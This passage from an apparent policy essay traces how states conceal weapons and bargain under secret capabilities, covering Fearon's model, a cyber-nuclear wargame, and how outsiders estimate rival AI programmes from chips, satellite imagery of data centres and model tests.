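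The Soviet state, though, could stop its scientists from travelling, publishing or changing employers. A commercial AI developer has staff who leave for competitors, investors who want news and customers who use its products. A government AI project could impose stricter secrecy, but would probably recruit from the same people. Using biological weapons on a large scale also required production plants, storage and an open-air test site on an island in the Aral Sea, all of which a satellite could at least photograph, whereas copying an AI model requires no factory. And a better strain of plague did not help its makers invent the next one, but an AI model can help its developers build its successor.

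The most important difference is what was secret. Biopreparat hid its purpose, and the convention banned the whole activity, so proof that the programme existed was proof of a violation. An inspector at an AI company already expects to find people building a powerful model, and has to work out how capable it is.

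## 1991 to 2023: weapons that lose their value once revealed

Moscow hid Biopreparat because it was illegal. Governments also hide some weapons that no treaty forbids, because those weapons work only while the enemy does not know about them. A secret way into a rival's computers, for instance, works only until the rival finds and closes it. The owner cannot publicize such a weapon the way Roswell Gilpatric publicized American bombers in 1961, so it cannot serve as a deterrent, just as the tactical warheads in Cuba deterred nobody while they were secret.

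Other weapons keep their value after the enemy learns of them. The US Air Force secretly flew the F-117, an attack aircraft that is hard to detect by radar, for several years before acknowledging it in November 1988. When F-117s bombed Baghdad in January 1991, Iraq had known about the aircraft for two years but still lacked the radar it needed to shoot one down.

Over the next three decades, political scientists tried to explain why a government would hide a weapon when showing it might settle a dispute without war, and how this secrecy affects the risk of war.

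### How a secret can rule out a bargain

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, began with the puzzle of why two sides fight when war is expensive for both and they would do better to agree on the likely result without fighting. He imagined two players dividing 100 dollars. Either can instead go to war, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 dollars to each, and both should prefer any split that gives each at least 31.

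More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let p be state A's chance of winning, and let a and b be what A and B each lose by fighting, whoever wins. War is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. Both prefer peace if A's share lies between p − a and p + b. This range is a + b wide, so there is more room for agreement when the states would lose more by fighting.

To show this, Fearon had to assume that the prize is divisible, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that there is a single true p. States can still estimate p differently, but rational states with the same information should reach the same estimate, so any difference in their estimates has to come from private information.

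In an invented example, A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.1. A has counted B's forces and thinks it would win with probability 0.6, so it will not accept less than 0.5. But B has a secret weapon that cuts A's real chance to 0.3. War is therefore worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to B, and B will not accept less than that. These minimums add up to 1.1, so no division of the prize satisfies both sides.

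| | A's chance of winning | Least A will take | Most B will concede | B's share in a bargain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A does not know about the weapon | 0.6 in A's view, 0.3 in fact | 0.5 | 0.4 | No bargain |
| A knows and cannot repair the weakness | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| A knows and repairs the weakness | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

A has made no mistake in reasoning, and a better analyst with the same evidence would have reached the same figure. Both sides would gain if A learned the truth but could do nothing about it. They could then agree to give A a share of 0.3, for example, which is better for A than the 0.2 it can expect from the war and better for B than 0.6.

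### Why B stays silent

B could simply tell A about the weapon, but A would have no reason to believe it. A B with no weapon would say the same thing, since a convincing bluff would raise its share from perhaps 0.3 to 0.6. Fearon showed that in a model of this sort a free announcement generally leaves A's demand, and the risk of war, exactly where they were. (Khrushchev's missile boast of 1959 was an exception for a while.)

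B therefore needs proof, but the proof may show A what to repair. If A makes the repair, A's chance of winning returns to 0.6, and B can expect at most 0.5 from a bargain. Fighting with the secret intact is worth 0.6 to B, so B does better to say nothing and go to war, even though the war destroys 0.2 of value that the two states could have shared.

This depends on how much of the damage A can repair. Suppose disclosure lets A restore its chance of winning only to r. The best bargain B can then get is worth 1.1 − r, which beats 0.6 if r is below 0.5. B should therefore disclose if A can undo less than two-thirds of the damage and B can bargain well enough to get the whole benefit of avoiding war. If the two sides split that benefit equally, B should disclose only if A can undo less than one-third of the damage.

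How fast A can make the repair also matters. If A needs a year, B can reveal the weapon and insist on a settlement at once. But A will be stronger after that year and can then reopen the settlement. Fearon treated this inability to promise future restraint as a separate cause of war.

B might also show that it is strong without showing why, for example by mobilising troops or by making a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon. Such signals are informative if a weaker state would be afraid to send them. Fearon pointed out that the most informative signals are often those that create a real risk of war, so trying to inform the other side can start the fighting.

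His historical case of hidden strength was the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its own army, which had fought little. The Tsar did not want an Asian war, but he refused serious concessions because he thought Japan would have to settle for less. Japanese leaders could hardly correct him, because he would not have believed claims about the quality of their troops, and explaining how they planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

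Prejudice, rather than a lack of information, may account for some of this. Most European observers shared the Russian view, and many Russians were contemptuous of the Japanese army. But the British, who were allied with Japan and had better information, rated Japanese forces more accurately. Fearon was cautious about how strongly the case supported the argument, and admitted that nobody had yet worked out the theory of concealed capabilities.

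### A suspects a weapon

So far A has not suspected that B has the weapon. Now suppose that A thinks there is a probability q that B has it, and that A can make one demand, which B must accept or fight over. (Fearon used a similar model.) B will accept a demand of up to 0.4 if it has the weapon and up to 0.7 if it doesn't.

A can demand 0.4 and be sure of getting it. Or it can demand 0.7, which succeeds if there is no weapon and otherwise leads to a war worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to A. The larger demand is worth, on average,

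0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q = 0.7 − 0.5q.

The larger demand is worth more than 0.4 whenever q is below 0.6. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that the weapon exists, the demand is worth 0.45, so A makes it and accepts a 50% chance of war.

A risks war because the larger demand might bring a much better peace, not because it prefers war. At q = 0.5, starting a war outright would be worth 0.35 to A on average, less than the safe 0.4. Better intelligence would help only if it moved q across the threshold. If an agency raised its estimate of the weapon's likelihood from 20 to 50 per cent, A's demand would remain the same.

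The threshold falls as war becomes more harmful to A. If that harm were ten times the value of the prize, A would demand 0.7 only if it thought the weapon less than about 3 per cent likely. Fearon's own result has a similar condition, that A must not be too afraid of the harm. That condition may well fail between nuclear powers, though each may still gamble over moves it expects to remain below the nuclear level.

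*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, adds that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads. The comparison is literally true of the example at q = 0.5. An observer who knew everything A knew could give the odds of war but would not know whether it was coming.

### States that make themselves hard to read

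In Fearon's account, states already have private information when bargaining starts. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, asked where that information comes from. In their models, two states start with no private information, invest in military strength, then bargain, and fight if the bargaining fails. Meirowitz and Sartori proved that in a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

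The example with A and B can be extended to show why, although it is simpler than their models because only B invests. Suppose that the secret weapon costs B 0.06 and that A cannot see whether B has bought it. B then has a reason to do the opposite of whatever A firmly believes. If A were sure that B had bought the weapon, A would demand only 0.4, so B could keep 0.6 without buying it. If A were sure that B had not, A would demand 0.7, and B would do better to buy the weapon and fight, for 0.6 − 0.06 = 0.54, than to accept 0.3.

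The only stable result is for both sides to choose at random. B buys the weapon with probability 0.6, which leaves A indifferent between its two demands, and A makes the large demand with probability 0.2. An unarmed B then gets 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54, the same as an armed one. War breaks out when A makes the large demand of an armed B, which happens 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 per cent of the time, even though neither side had a secret at the start or wanted a war.

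If A could see B's purchases and could respond only by bargaining, B would buy the weapon openly, A would demand 0.4 and there would be no war. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) also found that visible investment keeps the peace, but they attributed this to the threat of attack, which deters a state from arming. They found that when arming may go undetected, a rival may attack without conclusive evidence. This possibility came up again in the later debate over sabotaging AI projects.

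Meirowitz and Sartori said that their argument explains why states spend heavily on secrecy and why they often disagree about who is stronger. Both would also happen if governments hid weapons only to stop enemies from countering them. The proof establishes that states have an incentive to be unpredictable, but historians would need internal documents to show that a particular government acted on that incentive. The models also treat each state as one calculating player, which doesn't describe the US Air Force and Army arguing over Soviet missiles.

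### When it pays to reveal

In *Conceal or Reveal?* (winter 2019–20), Green and Long dealt directly with what they called clandestine capabilities, which need secrecy to be effective. They wrote that revealing such a capability may lead the adversary to take countermeasures, while concealing it leaves the adversary "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power". Most earlier scholars had concluded that states have little reason to reveal these capabilities. Green and Long thought this needed qualifying for long peacetime competitions, in which a government may wait decades for a war that never comes and would like some political benefit from its weapons in the meantime.

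They found that states are more likely to reveal a capability when the adversary may be unable to counter it or when the owner could duplicate it. In the example, the first condition corresponds to a repair that leaves A's chance of winning well below 0.6. The F-117 used over Baghdad is a real case, since it was hard to counter even after it became public. The second condition would apply to a government with three separate ways into an enemy's radar network. It can reveal one and still have two, although the enemy may then start looking for the others.

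Revealing a weapon can also spread it, or the knowledge behind it, to other states. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discussed this risk, known as technological diffusion, in *Correspondence*, an exchange with Green and Long. A rival that could not stop a new weapon might still learn enough to build one. The American government would then gain some deterrence now but face the same weapon later.

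Governments can also reveal part of a capability. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* examines different ways to do this through case studies of the F-117, two American bombers and the Homing Overlay Experiment, an American missile-defence test programme. For example, a government might announce that an aircraft exists but keep its radar signature secret. This works best when the fact that impresses an adversary is different from the fact the adversary needs to develop a countermeasure. With a flaw in a computer network, the two may be almost the same, because telling the owner which system has the flaw greatly shortens the search for it.

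*Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, uses a formal model and historical cases to identify three situations in which a state might reveal a secret during a crisis: as a substitute for direct military action, to reduce the risk in a contest of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. The brinkmanship case is the opposite of silent B, because a state that fears the crisis is getting out of hand may prefer to reveal the weapon and lose its military value, especially if it never wanted to use it.

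The historical record probably makes revelation look more common than it is, because capabilities that governments have kept hidden until now are missing from any list of cases. The Center for Global Security Research's *Clandestine Capabilities and Deterrence in World Politics* (2016) announced a seminar at which Long presented an early version of the argument. His examples came mainly from Cold War efforts to find the other side's missile submarines. Historians know about that work because governments eventually disclosed it or spies gave it away.

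### A secret way into nuclear command

A secret matters most in a nuclear crisis if it concerns whether the missiles will fire. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) examined cyber operations against an enemy's nuclear weapons or the networks that control them in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*. They thought people generally exaggerate cyberwar, because hacking seldom achieves much by itself and mostly supports other forces. But they made an exception for nuclear brinkmanship, in which each side raises the risk of war, hoping the other will back down first.

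Nuclear deterrence depends on both sides believing that the missiles would fire. Suppose one side has secretly hacked the other's network and can stop its missiles from firing. The hacked government holds firm because it thinks its deterrent is sound, and the hacker holds firm because it knows otherwise. This repeats the dispute between A and B, with missiles in place of a prize worth 1. The hacker cannot explain why it is confident, because the other side would then repair the network.

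In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, a report for the Nautilus Institute, Lindsay (2019) observed that adversaries have reasons to enter these networks even in peacetime, to gather intelligence. An intruder who does so may also be able to interfere with them. Lindsay listed confusion among decision-makers and "rational incentives to misrepresent the balance of power in a nuclear crisis" among the risks of attacks on nuclear command.

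Access to a network can also disappear overnight, for instance after a routine software update. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) quotes Gartzke and Lindsay, who thought this could create a "window of opportunity" in which the attacker would want to back up the cyber operation with mobilised forces before losing access.

Fearon's arithmetic shows why such windows are dangerous. Suppose that whoever strikes first wins 65 per cent of the time, and that war again reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Each side can get 0.55 by attacking, so each needs at least 0.55 to stay at peace. Together they need 1.1, but the whole prize is worth only 1. Even with complete information, they cannot make an agreement that both would keep. Fearon doubted that this problem had often caused a war on its own. He thought it more likely that it shrank the range of possible agreements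 and so made other disputes harder to settle.

Gartzke and Lindsay assume that the access works, that the attacker trusts it, and that the victim does not suspect it. There are no known cases of nuclear states disabling each other's command networks in a crisis, so the historical record cannot show whether leaders would trust such access.

### The cyber-nuclear wargame

Schneider and colleagues therefore asked 580 people to play a crisis game. They played in 115 teams over twelve runs, one online and the others at places including the Naval War College, Harvard, Sandia National Laboratories, Norway and Argentina. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and 56 per cent had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Some were students, and one was a former head of state. About one in six described themselves as nuclear experts, and roughly as many described themselves as experts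 on cyber technology or policy.

Four to six players formed the cabinet of "Our State" and chose roles such as head of state and minister of defence. Their opponent, "Other State", had comparable forces, including nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up a revolt in Our State's Gray Region, declared the region its own and threatened to defend it by any means. In the second, it invaded Our State, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. After each scenario, each team wrote a plan, choosing from sixteen kinds of action, and each player answered a survey alone. The two scenarios took about three hours in total.

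The organisers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups, which differed in whether the team had an exploit and whether it had a vulnerability. A team with an exploit had new access to Other State's nuclear command network that could cut off its ability to launch nuclear attacks. The exploit had a high probability of success, but nobody knew how long the access or the effect would last. A team with a vulnerability learned from its intelligence service that Other State had the same kind of access to Our State's network and thought it would probably work. The service also reported that it was unclear how to fix the problem. The two descriptions used nearly identical wording so that any difference in behaviour would come from which side held the exploit.

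None of the teams with only a vulnerability fired, although they should have been the first to do so if fear of losing one's weapons leads to early nuclear use.

| Group | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half as often as the exploit-only group | 92% | 11% |
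| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None given | None given | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None given | None given | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, only 9 per cent did, and all of them had an exploit. If the groups were about equal in size, the figures of 21 and 11 per cent represent roughly six teams and three. Half of all teams had an exploit, so if exploits made no difference, the chance of all nine being in that half would be about 1 in 500. This is decent evidence that exploits mattered. But the difference between six teams and three could easily be luck, and so could the difference of about four teams in nuclear alerts in the first scenario.

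Vulnerable teams mostly became more careful. In the vulnerability-only group, 60 per cent of players in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said that the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. No team cited fear of the vulnerability in its written plan as a reason for using them. But some players were restrained because they doubted that their missiles would work. One wrote that the team "didn't think we'd be able to". A real government in that position might give way, or it might look for a launch method that the enemy could not block.

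Some teams did the latter, planning to give lower-ranking commanders authority to fire or to automate retaliation. One team in the first scenario told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. It also planned to tell Other State about this order, presumably as a deterrent. Under such an order, a computer failure that looked like an attack could start a nuclear war. The team was not tempted to fire early, but its response to the vulnerability made an accident more likely.

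The teams with exploits were keen to use them. Forty-three plans in the second scenario explicitly discussed counterforce, meaning attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Twenty of these relied on a cyber attack against the command network, nineteen combined it with other operations such as air strikes, and four did not use it. Many players considered the exploit less escalatory than bombing because it was covert, but Other State's commanders might have disagreed if they lost contact with their missiles during an invasion.

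More strangely, just over 30 per cent of the teams with no exploit included one in their second plan anyway. They knew nothing about how such an attack would work, but some made it central to their strategy. As in the MIT games, players filled a gap in the scenario with an assumption. They assumed that a powerful country must have a suitable cyber weapon. Many vulnerable teams also planned to patch their own network, although the organisers had told them that nobody knew how.

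Schneider and colleagues concluded that overconfidence in one's own exploits was more dangerous than fear of the enemy's. The bargaining example fits this. Suppose B's secret weapon works with probability w, and A's chance of winning stays at 0.6 if it fails. War is then worth 0.3 + 0.3w to B. A still insists on 0.5, so B will accept the remaining 0.5 if w is no more than two-thirds. B therefore makes peace if it thinks the weapon has a 60 per cent chance of working, but goes to war if it thinks the chance is 90 per cent, even though A has the same information in both cases.

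The players may have been less overconfident than this suggests, because the organisers had told them that the exploit would probably work. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made it extremely powerful so that, if even this exploit had no effect, they could conclude that cyber operations would matter little. They acknowledged that a real exploit would be so effective only against a highly centralised network with few backups. The exploit did have an effect, so the result does not show what a weaker or less reliable one would do. The teams that invented exploits are better evidence of overconfidence, since nobody had told them that these would work.

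The teams also faced no live opponent. Each team made one plan per scenario, and the second scenario did not depend on the first plan. This made the 115 teams easy to compare. But people fear early nuclear use partly because leaders might see their command network failing and have minutes to decide what to do with the weapons they can still reach. Vulnerable teams knew that their command network could be attacked, but none had to respond to an attack in progress.

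No team discovered a vulnerability it had been unaware of, either. In the bargaining example, war comes from A's ignorance or from A gambling on a suspicion. The wargame put players in the position of B, or of an A that already knew about its weakness, so it could not show how an unsuspecting government behaves. The organisers could have added a group of teams, wrongly told them in their intelligence briefing that their networks were secure, and then let them discover the intrusion in a second move.

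Another limit was that the two states were equally strong, and at least 40 per cent of players said they would have used more cyber operations against a weaker or a stronger opponent. Players also knew that nobody would die, whereas real leaders would have far more reason to hesitate or to panic. The players' reluctance to use nuclear weapons may still reflect a real taboo, as Schneider and colleagues interpret it. In one team, the others "overruled and impeached" a head of state who wanted to fire.

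Schneider and colleagues recommended building nuclear command networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, so that an attacker could not be confident of shutting them down. Schneider (2026) later argued that highly centralised nodes can tempt an enemy into deliberate escalation, while complex networks that mix nuclear and other functions make inadvertent or accidental nuclear use more likely. Adding routes might therefore reduce the first risk but increase the second if it makes the network harder to understand.

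Governments could also agree to stay out of each other's nuclear command networks, but Schneider and colleagues saw no real way to verify such restraint. A government that searched its own networks and found no intruders still would not know whether its rival had kept the promise or had hidden its access well.

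## 2023 to 2026: what outsiders can see of a rival's AI programme

Many of the people who now estimate other countries' AI programmes work outside government. In 1960 only intelligence agencies had overhead photographs of suspected Soviet missile sites. Today a research group can buy satellite pictures of a data centre, look up its building permits and test any model the developer releases. The evidence about chips and buildings is fairly good, but there is patchier evidence about what developers achieve with them, and much of it comes from the developers.

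### Chips

AI chips are easier to follow than most goods because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three firms make the special memory AI chips need, and one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Analysts can therefore trace chips from production to buyers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and smaller or unknown companies own the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

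A rival could also smuggle parts and make extra chips in secret, but the gain would be limited. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, is short of memory. Epoch AI expects the American designer Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. Nvidia's computing output would then be 99 times Huawei's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, its output would rise elevenfold but still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

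Sales records show who owns chips, but the owner may rent them to someone else. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that researchers have a reasonable idea of how many chips China made and bought in 2025, but do not know how much computing Chinese firms rent from American and other foreign providers. The providers do not publish the figure. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on chips that analysts have counted as American.

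Chip counts can also mislead analysts who take performance figures from data sheets. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable, so developers get less performance from them than the specifications suggest.

### Electricity, cooling and satellite pictures

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so outsiders can estimate its computing capacity from its cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts identify the type of cooling unit in a satellite picture, count the units, measure the fans and work out how much heat such equipment usually removes. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute,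 which converts to about 212 megawatts.

The method can also fail badly. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got a figure of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, which is much more accurate than the missile-gap estimates were.

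In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. By November a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 still had more computing capacity. Analysts usually express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. The table adds Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia and divides each site's computing capacity by its power. The figures come from Epoch AI, including its *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

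| Site | Power for computing | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Horinger (Huawei) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

A megawatt at Colossus 2 supports about two and a half times as much computing as a megawatt at Horinger, because the chips are better. An analyst who gets the power right but guesses the wrong chip can therefore make a large error in estimating a site's computing capacity. Epoch AI often has to infer the chip from the site's owner and opening date.

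Analysts followed the construction of Horinger in satellite images. An image from June 2025 showed coloured smears on some of the first building's cooling fans. Satellite cameras typically record different colours at slightly different moments, so the smears meant that the fans were turning. In March 2026 there was water vapour above the first building but none above the second, which still had a crane over it. By May the second building's fans were also turning and there were cars outside. A third building was running by 18 August. Over those fourteen months, Epoch AI's estimate of the site's computing capacity rose from 19,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents.

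The pictures can't show whether the chips in a building are training a new model, answering customers' questions or doing both. Epoch AI often does not know who uses a site or how much of it they use, because AI companies keep many of their rental agreements secret.

Company announcements give outsiders only some of the missing information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements with satellite images of the first Colossus site and a site in the United Arab Emirates, and finds that the announcements did not always match the images.

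On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its list covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the rest need not be secret, because the list largely leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and small sites are hard to find. The list also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that rate a year-old record is too low by a factor of about 3.3.

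### Hiding a data centre

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a data centre must be before outsiders can no longer find it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and fits into a fairly small building, but it needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of that size. A site with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

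Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that outsiders could still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to conceal them. This threshold comes from a single test of a program that searched satellite pictures. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. False alarms would also matter in a real search, because a program that wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand would raise a thousand of them in a country with a million candidate buildings.

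A hidden site at the limit of detection could still train a model of the same generation as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. That is somewhat more than outside estimates for GPT-4's training. The site could not train a model that needed a hundred times as much compute.

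A government that wanted to hide a larger site might put it underground or inside a factory that already used a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide. Their count of missing chips gives a very rough ceiling of about a million H100-equivalents for any single site.

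Putting the chips under the sea would be harder. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines what 100,000 H100s would need there. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would not. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 would have about one every half hour, and technicians cannot enter a sealed capsule on the seabed to reconnect a cable.

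Once the capsules were running, their heat would probably be undetectable except in shallow, calm water. Outsiders would have a better chance of detecting them during construction and maintenance. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure vessels, and only about 60 cable-laying ships exist worldwide. Teague and colleagues considered underground or disguised sites on land more likely than underwater ones.

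Splitting the work between several small sites may be easier still. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run, and therefore preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also thought that such decentralised training would be hard to detect through satellite pictures, inspections and suppliers' records.

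On this evidence, a state could hide tens of thousands of chips but would find it very hard to hide a data centre the size of Colossus 2. How much a smaller hidden site could achieve depends on its engineers' methods.

### The same chips, different results

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which made developers roughly three times as efficient each year. In December 2025, Epoch AI suggested about six times a year, though that figure is very uncertain.

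Over two years, these rates give 3 × 3 = 9 and 6 × 6 = 36. An analyst who knows that a company has used the same 100,000 chips throughout might conclude that they now do the work of 900,000 chips running the old methods, or of 3.6 million. The hardware count is exact and the answer still varies by a factor of four. (The 95 per cent interval in Ho and colleagues' own study is wider, with a halving time between 5 and 14 months, which gives anything from about 3 to 28 over two years.)

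This fourfold difference concerns the pace of the whole field, not how far one developer might secretly be ahead of another. Competitors read many of the same papers and hire from one another, so they share much of any gain. For example, a developer might become six times as efficient each year, with a threefold improvement coming from methods everyone shares. If it keeps the remaining factor of two secret, it will be twice as efficient as its rival after one year and four times as efficient after two. If each secret leaks after six months, its advantage never exceeds the square root of two, or about 1.4. An outsider therefore needs to know how fast methods leak as well as how fast they improve.

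A developer can also save compute through distillation, in which it puts many questions to a competitor's stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, Chinese models may be better than you would expect from their developers' chips, but those developers may be less able to advance without American models. The committee's report also argues for penalties against this extraction. Part of the report is a classified annex, so outsiders can't check all of its evidence.

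### Papers, staff and spies

Published papers are the easiest way to learn about a rival's methods, but they contain only what the rival chose to disclose. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, the hardware and the amount of training compute, citing competition and safety. Georgy Flyorov inferred an American bomb project in 1942 because physicists had suddenly stopped publishing. Leading AI companies now keep many methods secret for ordinary commercial reasons, so a lack of papers is much weaker evidence of a particular breakthrough.

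Job advertisements can show what a company plans to build, and researchers who change employers take knowledge with them. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, which suggests that they took such leaks seriously. Outsiders who track well-known researchers, including those returning to China, can also misjudge where good work will come from. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company founded and owned by Liang Wenfeng, who also founded an investment fund, recruited many young graduates at home. Liang said in 2024 that nobody on the team behind one of its main models had returned from abroad.

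Spies and hackers can get information that the developer never meant to publish. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 files about the company's AI computing systems over about a year. The New York Times reported that in 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company built its models. A thief who copied a finished model could test its capabilities and also use them, whereas Oleg Penkovsky could bring the CIA a missile manual but not a working missile.

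In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) warned that American and Chinese firms were renting space in the same data centres, where an intruder could plant a device near a rival's machines without having to hack into them from outside.

Leaked information still needs checking. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examined a leaked transcript in which Liang discussed DeepSeek's computing resources and Huawei's chips, and compared his claims with technical papers, supply-chain data and other public evidence. Liang was in a position to know, but he could have exaggerated even in private.

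### DeepSeek and the measured lag

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said the United States was two or three years ahead of China in AI. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on several tests of reasoning. A week later Nvidia lost almost 600 billion dollars of its market value in one day.

Many investors had focused on the cost of V3, the earlier model on which DeepSeek had built R1. In its paper on V3, DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about 5.6 million dollars' worth at 2 dollars an hour. It explained that this left out the research and experiments before the final training. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for that training, while SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of various kinds. Both numbers could be right,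 since the estimate covers all the chips DeepSeek could use, not just those used for one training run.

Outsiders underrated DeepSeek before January 2025, and some then concluded that it had made expensive chips unnecessary. They misjudged it more because they weren't paying attention than because it was secretive. DeepSeek had published V3 and its paper in December 2024 and an earlier version that May, and its parent fund was known to own about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. Anthropic competed with DeepSeek and Amodei wanted tighter chip controls, but later official tests showed a similar lag.

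In November 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in tests that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best Chinese model up to then but still behind the leading American ones. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put the model about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

DeepSeek's paper was more favourable, putting V4 three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that V4 scored lower on CAISI's private tests than in DeepSeek's own report. Private tests have an advantage because a developer may have trained its model, deliberately or not, on public test questions.

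In May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag for open models, which anyone can download and run, at four months. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but the two categories are not the same, so this figure does not directly contradict CAISI's.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, January 2025 | DeepSeek V3 with American models | 7–10 months |
| DeepSeek's paper, as reported by the Council on Foreign Relations | DeepSeek V4 with the frontier | 3–6 months |
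| CAISI, tests of April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models with the frontier | 4 months |

Estimates of the trend also differ. The Decoder contrasts CAISI's finding of a widening gap with an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which the gap stayed fairly steady. CAISI belongs to one of the governments in the race, which is a reason to compare its results with others but not to discard them. By July, Moonshot had a newer model, Kimi K3, and DW (2026) described China as only a few months behind. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months.

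These estimates range from three to ten months, compared with the two or three years Schmidt had suggested. All of them concern models that outsiders can test.

### Doubts that remain with full access

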